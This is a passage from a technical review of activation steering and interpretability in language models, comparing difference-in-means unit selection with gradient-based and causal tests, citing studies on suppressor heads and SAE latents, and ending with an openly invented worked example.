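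Mean replacement at 2 gives this pair a dose of 0, which removes the difference between the two statements. But if another pair has activations of 2.2 and 2.0, replacing 2.2 with 2.0 gives a dose of −1, which is a complete swap. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, mean replacement produced doses as large as 5.1 in absolute value.

Resample ablation replaces a unit's activation with its activation on another, randomly chosen input. If that input comes from the same task and has the same label, the dose is close to 1 and little changes. If it has the opposite label, the dose is close to −1. Some of the variation in measured self-repair may therefore come from the choice of replacement.

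The final normalisation can also make a head that supports the right token seem to oppose it, if only that token's score is measured. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing one head in the last layer of Pythia 160M could raise the right token's score even when the head's direct effect on that score was positive. Measuring the score relative to a rival token's avoids most of this problem, since rescaling affects both.

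### Opposition that depends on the task and on training

Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found heads in three Pythia models that opposed the right answer. Each prompt contained four pairs of numbers labelled A or B by a hidden rule, and the model had to label a fifth pair. Among heads sensitive to the example labels, Wang identified "writers", which supported the right answer, and "cancellers", which opposed it. There were 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head once for each task in which it had a role.

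In one setting, zeroing the writers lowered the right answer's lead by 0.25 and zeroing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Zeroing both groups together left it unchanged.

Zeroing the cancellers also raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points in all six combinations of model and rule type. This is weaker evidence than the change in the lead, because replacing the writers with their averages also raised accuracy on one of the two rule types, by 4.0 to 8.8 points. If the number pairs were drawn evenly, about 71% of the right answers for that type had the same label, so an edit could have raised accuracy just by making the model choose that label more often.

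A head's role can change with the task. On an antonym task, one group of cancellers supported the right answer, and zeroing the group lowered that answer's score by 1.56. A difference in means calculated on one task is therefore an unreliable guide to editing the model for another.

Roles also change during training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed Pythia models learning the name task. Early in training, the models prefer the name that appears twice, which is the wrong answer. At its low point, the 160-million-parameter model ranked the right name higher on only 31.7% of prompts. Some heads were already copying the repeated name, but the head that would later suppress it was barely active:

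| Stage of training | Attention to the repeated name | Direct effect on that name's score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest accuracy | 0.0088 | −0.034 |
| 1,000 steps later | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| End of training | 0.934 | −6.22 |

Copying the head's final weights into the early model closed 35% of the gap between the early and final preference for the right name. In two larger models, the same test closed 68% and 41% of the gap. By the end of training, replacing the head's output with its average reduced the right name's lead by 2.66, so suppressing this head does harm. If the head is more active when the model is closer to outputting the wrong name, the direction rule could select it for suppression. However, Dahiya and Blondin did not compare its activity on right and wrong answers.

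They also replaced the whole residual stream at the second mention of the repeated name. In the 160-million-parameter model, this raised the correct name's lead by 0.953 at the low point but lowered it by 4.123 at the end of training. The original activations at that position had gone from harming the answer to supporting it, so an intervention has to be tested again after further training.

### Units that suppress a rival

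Not every suppressor is a problem for the direction rule. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained transcoders on FLUX.1 [schnell], a diffusion model that generates images from text. Transcoders are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. One transcoder feature was active on the word "dog" and reduced the activity of features for cats.

This feature accompanies dogs but opposes cats rather than dogs. Following the rule to turn dogs into cats would mean suppressing it, which is the right direction. But reversing its contribution alone, at 60 times its normal strength, produced no cats in 36 images. Reversing the dog features alone at the same strength removed the dog from 29 of 36 images and produced a cat in only one.

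Reversing both at lower strengths produced a cat in 36.1% of images. As Mazur and colleagues acknowledge, the edit to the dog features also differed in strength between these conditions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the suppressor's contribution. Still, an edit in the right direction can evidently have no visible effect until another unit changes too.

### How to recognise an opposing unit

The first step is to compare the unit's output vector with the output it accompanies. If $u_t$ and $u_r$ are the directions that the model uses to score the chosen token and a rival, a neuron's direct effect on the difference between their scores, apart from the final normalisation, is

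$$a_j\,w_j\cdot(u_t-u_r)$$

A negative result means the neuron directly opposes the chosen token. The calculation has to include the neuron's activation, because the activation may be negative. Oskin (2026) found in *Through the Looking Glass* that, in models with gated neurons, nearly half of the components supporting a prediction had negative activations. A list of the tokens that such a component's output vector promotes would give the wrong sign for the component's effect on them.

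The second step is to measure the unit's total effect by changing its activation and running the later layers again. Suppose a unit directly adds 0.2 to an answer's score but also activates a later unit that subtracts 0.5. Its total effect is −0.3, so suppressing it raises the answer's score. The direct effect helps explain this result, but the choice between suppressing and amplifying depends on the total effect.

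Total effects can also hide a unit's opposition to the output, because suppressors compensate for one another. When McDougall and colleagues removed the copy-suppression head from GPT-2 Small, a second suppressing head in the next layer often made up for part of the lost suppression. A suppressor may therefore have a small total effect only because another can compensate for its removal.

### How common opposition is

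Direct opposition is very common. Across 18 models, Oskin found that the contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. At that median, the contributions for the token added up to about eight times the net contribution, and the opposing contributions cancelled about seven-eighths of them.

Most of this opposition comes from many components that each contribute a little. Oskin looked for groups of components dedicated to suppressing a particular rival token and found none. The copy-suppression head is consistent with this, since it acts on almost any word the model is about to repeat. Strong suppressors like this head seem to be rarer. McDougall and colleagues identified three of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small that stood out for making the model less confident, and found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models.

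These figures don't give the failure rate of the direction rule. A neuron that opposes the predicted token by the same amount on every prompt adds to Oskin's total, but its difference in means is zero, so the rule would not select it. The studies that measured total effects chose their units in other ways. Ahmad and colleagues chose them by the words that the output vectors promote or suppress, and Wang chose them by sensitivity to the labels in the prompt. None of these studies took the units with the largest differences in means and counted how many opposed the output on which they were more active.

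## Comparing activation differences with measured effects

To estimate how often the direction rule fails, researchers would have to choose units from recordings and then measure each one's effect. Guo and colleagues did something close to this with sparse autoencoder latents in four models. The short prompts came from eleven tasks, including capital cities, antonyms, subtraction and the name task described earlier. They used 7,063 prompts to choose latents and 1,755 others to test them.

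The researchers measured the log-probability of the right answer instead of labelling each output right or wrong. For each latent, they fitted a line to this log-probability against the latent's activity at the last prompt token, comparing only prompts with the same task, answer and length. The line's slope serves as δ. A positive slope means the latent is more active when the model gives the right answer a higher probability. They then changed the latents and compared the results with the slopes and with gradients.

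### Slopes, gradients and measured effects

One test used the latents with the largest slopes, about ten per task and 380 latent-task pairs in total. The researchers added and subtracted a small amount of each latent's direction at the last prompt token. In another test, they zeroed latents one at a time, at every token except the first.

| Model | Small steering: slope has the wrong sign | Zeroing: gradient has the right sign | Zeroing: slope has the right sign |
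|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 97% | 35% |

In the steering test, the gradient had the right sign in all 380 cases. This is unsurprising because the edits were so small that they typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%.

The slopes' errors in that test are harder to interpret, because sampling noise alone would make the slope and gradient disagree in sign about 48% of the time, even if every slope's true value equalled the gradient. The 80 cases in which both were clearly different from zero give a better estimate. The signs were opposite in 22 of these (28%). Among latents that the researchers selected with a statistical importance test instead of by slope, the figure was 27 of 141 (19%). These are the closest figures to a failure rate for the direction rule on single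 units, although they concern latents and a model's confidence in right answers, not neurons and errors.

The slopes did worse than a coin toss in the zeroing test, but this may not mean they are systematically misleading. The researchers counted a prediction of no change as a miss, and a line fitted at the last token always predicts no change for a latent that is inactive there.

Zeroing a latent had a more than negligible first-order effect in 548 cases. The slope predicted little or no change in 217 of them, a change with the wrong sign in 114, and a change with the right sign in the other 217. About two-thirds of the misses were predictions of little or no change. When the slope did predict a change, it had the right sign 66% of the time.

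Recording at more tokens doesn't solve the problem. Averaging each latent's activity over all prompt tokens removed nearly all of these blanks, but the slope's sign then differed from the gradient's for 16% to 54% of latents, depending on the model and the kind of average.

A latent's rank in a ranking from recordings can be a poor guide to how much editing it changes the output. After "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. The importance test had selected 39 latents for this task. Zeroing the top-ranked one raised the probability only to 0.353, while zeroing the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the second edit changed the residual stream only a quarter as much. On the study's standardised scale, the gradient-based predictions for the two edits were 0.012 and 0.224, and the measured changes were 0.015 and 0.201.

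The direction was less of a problem in this example, because the 23rd latent's negative slope correctly implied that zeroing it would raise the answer's probability. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing the overall results, by a rule that required gradient-based selection to do better. It therefore illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

### Choosing a group of latents

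The researchers also compared ways of choosing up to ten latents per task, which they then zeroed together on held-out prompts. One ranked latents by |δ|, the absolute difference in average activation between prompts where the right answer had a high probability and prompts where it had a low one. Another used gradients to find the set with the largest combined first-order effect.

The gradient-based sets had a larger effect than the |δ| sets in 24 of 28 combinations of model and task. In Gemma 2 9B, their average effect was 2.17 standard deviations of the answer's log-probability, compared with about 0.37 for the |δ| sets. In Gemma 2 2B, the two methods tied at about 0.51. The overall advantage was no longer statistically significant after correction for the study's five comparisons.

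The gradient method probably does better partly because it accounts for the sign of each latent's effect. It picks latents that all push the answer's probability the same way when zeroed, to maximise their combined effect, whereas a ranking by |δ| ignores direction. Guo and colleagues did not test suppressing some of the |δ| latents and amplifying others, as the direction rule requires.

### Latents that detect a word and latents that produce it

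A difference in means depends on what activates a unit, which may have little to do with what the unit promotes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, proposed a score for each. Both start from the 20 tokens that a latent's direction promotes most, a list they call $\ell$. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that are on this list:

$$S_{in}=\frac{|\{t\in T: t\in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

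Here $T$ contains the token with the highest activation from each of up to 100 texts. The output score requires an intervention. The researchers ran the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplified the latent. They then took the highest-ranked token from the list and calculated

$$P=\Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

where $p$ is the token's probability, $r$ is its rank and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is $P$ with the edit minus $P$ without it.

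Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Latents in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores but output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to have the reverse. Few latents scored high on both.

One latent in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model write "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 promoted "hair" and had an output score of 0.81, although its input score was 0. Amplifying it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

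Keeping only latents with an output score above 0.9 roughly doubled how often the steered text contained words from the latent's list. Discarding the same number at random made no significant difference. This test favours the score because both use the same word list.

AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, provides a more independent test. Another model judges whether the steered text expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. Filtering by output score raised the results from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another, gains of 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold over the unfiltered run. Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold because they compare their results with lower scores from an earlier study. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

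If a word is more common under one label, a latent that only detects that word will have a large δ, but suppressing or amplifying it may have little effect on the label. The output score can exclude many such latents, but it measures only the effect of strong amplification, so it gives little information about whether suppression would work.

### Why one direction works only in some contexts

A direction that promotes a concept after one prompt may fail to do so after another. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, split the first-order effect of steering into three factors. Let $p$ be the model's next-token probabilities, let $r$ be 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others, and let $z'$ be the change in each token's score per unit of steering. The concept's total probability then changes at the rate

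$$\sigma_p(z')\;\sigma_p(r)\;\text{Corr}_p(r,z')$$

where the standard deviations and the correlation weight each token by its probability.

Capacity, $\sigma_p(z')$, measures how much the direction changes the model's output overall. Responsiveness, $\sigma_p(r)$, equals $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q$ is the probability that the concept's tokens already have, so it is close to zero when the concept is very unlikely or almost certain. Alignment, $\text{Corr}_p(r,z')$, measures whether the direction favours the concept's tokens over others, and is the only factor that can be negative.

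Suppose a direction raises the scores of the concept's tokens by 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. If $q$ is 0.5, capacity and responsiveness are both 0.5 and alignment is 1, so the probability rises at a rate of 0.25. If $q$ is 0.001, the rate is about 0.001. If the direction instead lowers the same scores by 1, alignment is −1 and the rate at $q=0.5$ is −0.25.

Shafran and Geva tested this with difference-in-means vectors for 50 concepts in four models, on 16,000 passages of web text. They compared the top and bottom quarters of cases on each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. When alignment was low, the vector could make its own concept less likely, which may explain anti-steerable examples.

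The researchers also calculated which direction would best promote each concept in each context. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two different contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A difference in means is a single average over many contexts, so it can't match the best direction in all of them.

Alignment can vary even within a prompt. The researchers gave a model the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and steered it towards "green" at different tokens. The output was more than three times as sensitive to edits at the last token as at earlier ones. But alignment was 0.14 at the last token and 0.88 at the word "green", so the first-order effect was 3.2 times larger at "green".

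Shafran and Geva measured which directions in the residual stream the output was most sensitive to. To improve steering, they trained each probe to use only the top 128. These causal probes raised the median steering score by 29% compared with ordinary probes, with gains ranging from 17% in Llama 3.1 8B to 118% in Gemma 2 9B, but median accuracy in detecting the concept fell from 93.8% to 90.4%.

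Causal probes often steered about as well as plain difference-in-means vectors, so much of the gain was just catching up with a simpler method. The restriction removes directions that have little effect on the rest of the model, but it doesn't check whether the remaining ones change the output in the intended way.

### Ranking by association and by effect

Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, ranked the same units in both ways. Their units were single dimensions of the output of selected attention heads, in five models that had to copy a website's name or IP address from a short record in the prompt. The causal ranking measured how much zeroing a dimension lowered the log-probability of the right answer. The other ranking used information gain, another name for the mutual information described earlier:

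$$IG=H(Y)-\sum_b P(b)\,H(Y\mid b)$$

Here $Y$ indicates whether the prompt is one of these copying tasks or an ordinary arithmetic question, $b$ indicates which of eight ranges the activation falls in, and $H$ is entropy.

The rankings had the same top dimension in only one of the five models. In three others, the top dimensions were different but belonged to the same head, and in the last they belonged to different heads. Comparing only the top dimensions may exaggerate the disagreement, because arithmetic questions and network records differ in so many ways that dozens of dimensions could separate them almost equally well.

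The same unit could also have opposite signs of δ in different datasets. Kadir and colleagues trained detectors that used only the top causal dimension. In four models, these had AUROCs between 0.969 and 1.000 on held-out prompts from the original source. On network records from a different source, mixed with trivia questions, three of the five detectors scored below 0.5. In Qwen3.5 9B, the AUROC fell from 1.000 to 0.285, so the dimension's association with network records had reversed. Detectors that used all the dimensions of the selected heads still scored at least 0.971.

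Choosing units by their effects can also improve steering. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, did this for long responses, using pairs of prompts such as one asking for prose and one asking for verse. They first let the model answer both. They then returned to the prose prompt, replaced one head's output with its output from the verse prompt, and measured

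$$\log \pi(\text{verse answer})-\log \pi(\text{prose answer})$$

where π is the probability of the whole answer. Heads that raised this difference most were the strongest candidates for steering. The same procedure covered refusals and critical feedback.

Averaged over three models, three tasks, three steering methods and many strengths, steering succeeded 40% of the time with heads chosen by the causal ranking, 34% with heads chosen by how well a probe could detect the behaviour, and 27% with random heads. For difference-in-means steering alone, the averages were 51%, 37% and 32%. Heads chosen by probe did better in some combinations. For example, when the researchers replaced head outputs with average values in Qwen 14B, steering on the verse task succeeded 45% of the time with those heads and 20% with the causally ranked ones.

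Choosing heads by the effect of zeroing them gave only 26% success, no better than choosing at random. A head that matters when removed is not necessarily a good one to push towards a new behaviour, so researchers should test heads with an edit similar to the one they plan to make.

### Multiplying δ by the gradient

Replacing every head's output in turn is slow, so Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also tried an approximation. They multiplied the difference in each head's activations between the two prompts by the gradient of the score above, which takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts for all heads together. This also gave 40% success. (The printed formula subtracts the activations in the opposite order, which would reverse every head's score. The matching results suggest that the experiments used the right order.)

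The same calculation works for neurons. If $F$ measures how strongly the model favours the unwanted output, the ranking score is

$$\delta_j\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}$$

To first order, the direction rule is right only when this product is positive.

The product can produce a very different ranking from δ alone:

| Neuron | δ | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
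| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| C | 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Neuron A has the largest δ but hardly affects the output. Neuron B has the largest gradient, but its activation barely differs between the labels. Neuron C matters most, and the direction rule would change it the wrong way.

If the edit varies between inputs, researchers need to multiply the edit by the gradient for each input and then average the products, because multiplying the averages omits the edit–gradient covariance described earlier. In the zeroing experiments, Guo and colleagues found that this covariance was larger than the effect calculated from the averages for 17% to 52% of latents, depending on the model. Including it reversed the predicted sign for 4% to 26%.

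Gradients also become unreliable for large edits. When Guo and colleagues steered by as much as a latent's highest recorded activation, the gradient had the right sign for 93% to 98% of latents. At five times that amount, the measured effect per unit differed from the gradient by more than half the gradient's size for most of the latents chosen by the importance test. For small edits, the gradient identified the latent with the largest effect in all 28 combinations of model and task. It did so in 16 combinations when the edit equalled the maximum activation, and in 5 when the edit was five times the maximum. Choosing latents at random would succeed in about 3.

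Saturation can hide a large effect even when the edit is modest for the network. Suppose a model gives one of two answers a probability of 0.999, and a neuron contributes 10 to that answer's lead in score. The probability changes by only 0.001 per unit of lead here, so the gradient predicts that zeroing the neuron will lower it by 0.01. Zeroing the neuron actually reduces the lead from 6.9 to −3.1 and the probability to about 0.04. Using the lead as $F$ avoids this error because the neuron contributes to it linearly. Saturation inside the network requires other remedies, such as averaging the gradient over several points between the original and edited activations.

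When a model freely writes a long answer, a small edit can change one early word and, as a result, the rest of the answer. A gradient calculated on the original text doesn't include that change. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring two complete answers that the model had already written, and their gradient method did as well as the full interventions. So gradients can work for long answers if a few fixed responses represent the behaviour well. Otherwise, researchers have to generate new answers with the edit in place and grade them.

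### Why to match prompts and test both directions

In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) compared how much risk Gemma 3 4B takes after paper gains or losses and after settled ones. They wrote 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the gain or loss was settled, and computed a difference-in-means vector that separated new prompts of the two kinds.

Across all prompts, activations further along the vector seemed to go with larger bets. An increase of one standard deviation predicted a bet 84 Swiss francs higher, on a scale from 1 to 1,000. After the researchers controlled for the prompt's topic, the amount at stake and similar features, the predicted increase fell to 5 francs and was no longer significant. Within matched pairs, the correlation was 0.07. Most of the association therefore came from other differences between the prompts.

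Steering towards "settled" at a strength of 50 raised the average bet by 7.24 francs. Taken alone, this might look like a weak effect in one direction. But steering by the same amount towards "on paper" raised it by 11.80 francs. If $\Delta_+$ and $\Delta_-$ are the changes after adding and subtracting the vector, we can separate the two parts:

$$\text{directional}=\frac{\Delta_+-\Delta_-}{2},\qquad \text{common}=\frac{\Delta_++\Delta_-}{2}$$

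The directional part is −2.28 francs and the common part is 9.52 francs, so most of the change did not depend on the vector's sign. The median change was zero in both directions.

The task required exactly two whole numbers, one for the bet and one for the level of risk. With the vector subtracted at a strength of 50, the model broke this rule in 222 of 648 answers. Discarding these answers can by itself shift the average if they are more common for some kinds of prompt, so Walsh and Barkett compared each remaining answer with the model's answer to the same prompt without the subtraction.

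### A procedure for choosing the direction

Together, these studies suggest a sequence of tests that starts with cheap ones and leaves the expensive ones for the few units that remain.

| Step | What it rules out | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Match prompts across labels | Differences due to subject, wording or length | Fewer usable outputs, and no protection against differences that nobody thought to match |
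| Compute δ | Units with no average difference, though some of these may still affect the output | Little beyond recording activations |
| Check the sign of δ times the gradient | Units that the model ignores, and units that push the other way | One forward and one backward pass per input for all units together, plus a smooth score |
| Make small changes in both directions on held-out inputs | Errors in the gradient, lucky selection, and damage common to both directions | Two runs per unit and input |
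| Repeat with random units | Effects that any edit of the same size would have | Two more runs per random unit and input |
| Count reversals | A good average that hides inputs moving the wrong way | No extra runs, but enough inputs to compare subgroups |
| Grade finished answers and test other abilities | Apparent gains from refusals, broken formats or general damage | Generating and grading full answers under every condition |

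The gradient step saves the most time. With 400 inputs, it covers all of Llama 3 8B's roughly 459,000 neurons in 400 forward and 400 backward passes. Zeroing each neuron separately on the same inputs would take about 184 million forward passes. Testing the best 100 neurons in both directions takes 80,000 forward passes.

Random units are an imperfect control because editing them may disturb the model less than editing selected ones, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found with steering directions. Researchers can scale the edits so that each adds a vector of the same length to the residual stream. They can also include units that have a similar δ but a gradient close to zero. If editing these units has the same effect as editing the selected ones, using the gradient has not improved the selection.

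### A worked case

The neuron from the opening example averages 1.2 on wrong answers and 1.0 on right ones. Its δ is +0.2, so following the direction rule means suppressing it. The numbers that follow are invented to show how the tests work together.

The researcher first pairs each question the model gets wrong with one it gets right, matching them on subject, form and approximate length. In the matched set, the neuron's mean activation is 1.15 on wrong answers and 1.05 on right ones. Half of the original difference came from the choice of questions, but the remaining δ of +0.1 still favours suppression.

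$F$ is the log-probability of the model's most likely wrong answer minus that of the right answer, where both answers are fixed text. At the last prompt token, the neuron's average gradient is −0.3, so δ times the gradient is −0.03. The neuron is more active when the errors occur but seems to make them less likely, so following the direction rule would increase them.

Next, the researcher adds 0.5 to the neuron's activation on 400 held-out questions, then subtracts 0.5. The gradient predicts changes in $F$ of −0.15 and +0.15. The measured averages are −0.14 and +0.12, which gives a directional part of −0.13 and a common part of −0.01. For 20 random neurons from the same layer, with edits of matching size, the directional part ranges from −0.04 to 0.05. The chosen neuron's directional part is larger in magnitude than any of these, and its sign agrees with the gradient.

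Adding 0.5 lowers $F$ on 290 questions but raises it on 110. Eighty of those 110 questions offer a choice between two options. On such questions the neuron may push the model towards one option whether or not it is right, so the researcher decides to amplify the neuron only on open questions and checks this rule on 400 new questions.

Editing a single neuron rarely changes a finished answer, so for the last test the researcher edits 60 neurons together, all of which passed the earlier tests. The edit changes each neuron's activation in the direction that lowered $F$, whatever the sign of its δ. The opposite edit reverses the direction of all 60 changes.

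| Edit | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| 60 neurons, direction that lowered $F$ | 203 | 165 | 32 |
| 60 neurons, opposite direction | 196 | 189 | 15 |
| 60 random neurons | 199 | 182 | 19 |

The edit works in the expected direction, and reversing it has the opposite effect. Wrong answers fall by 15, right answers rise by 3, and the model declines 12 more questions. The neurons seem to affect mainly whether the model attempts an answer. If accuracy on unrelated tasks stays the same, the edit helps someone who prefers a refusal to a wrong answer, but does little for someone who wants more right answers.
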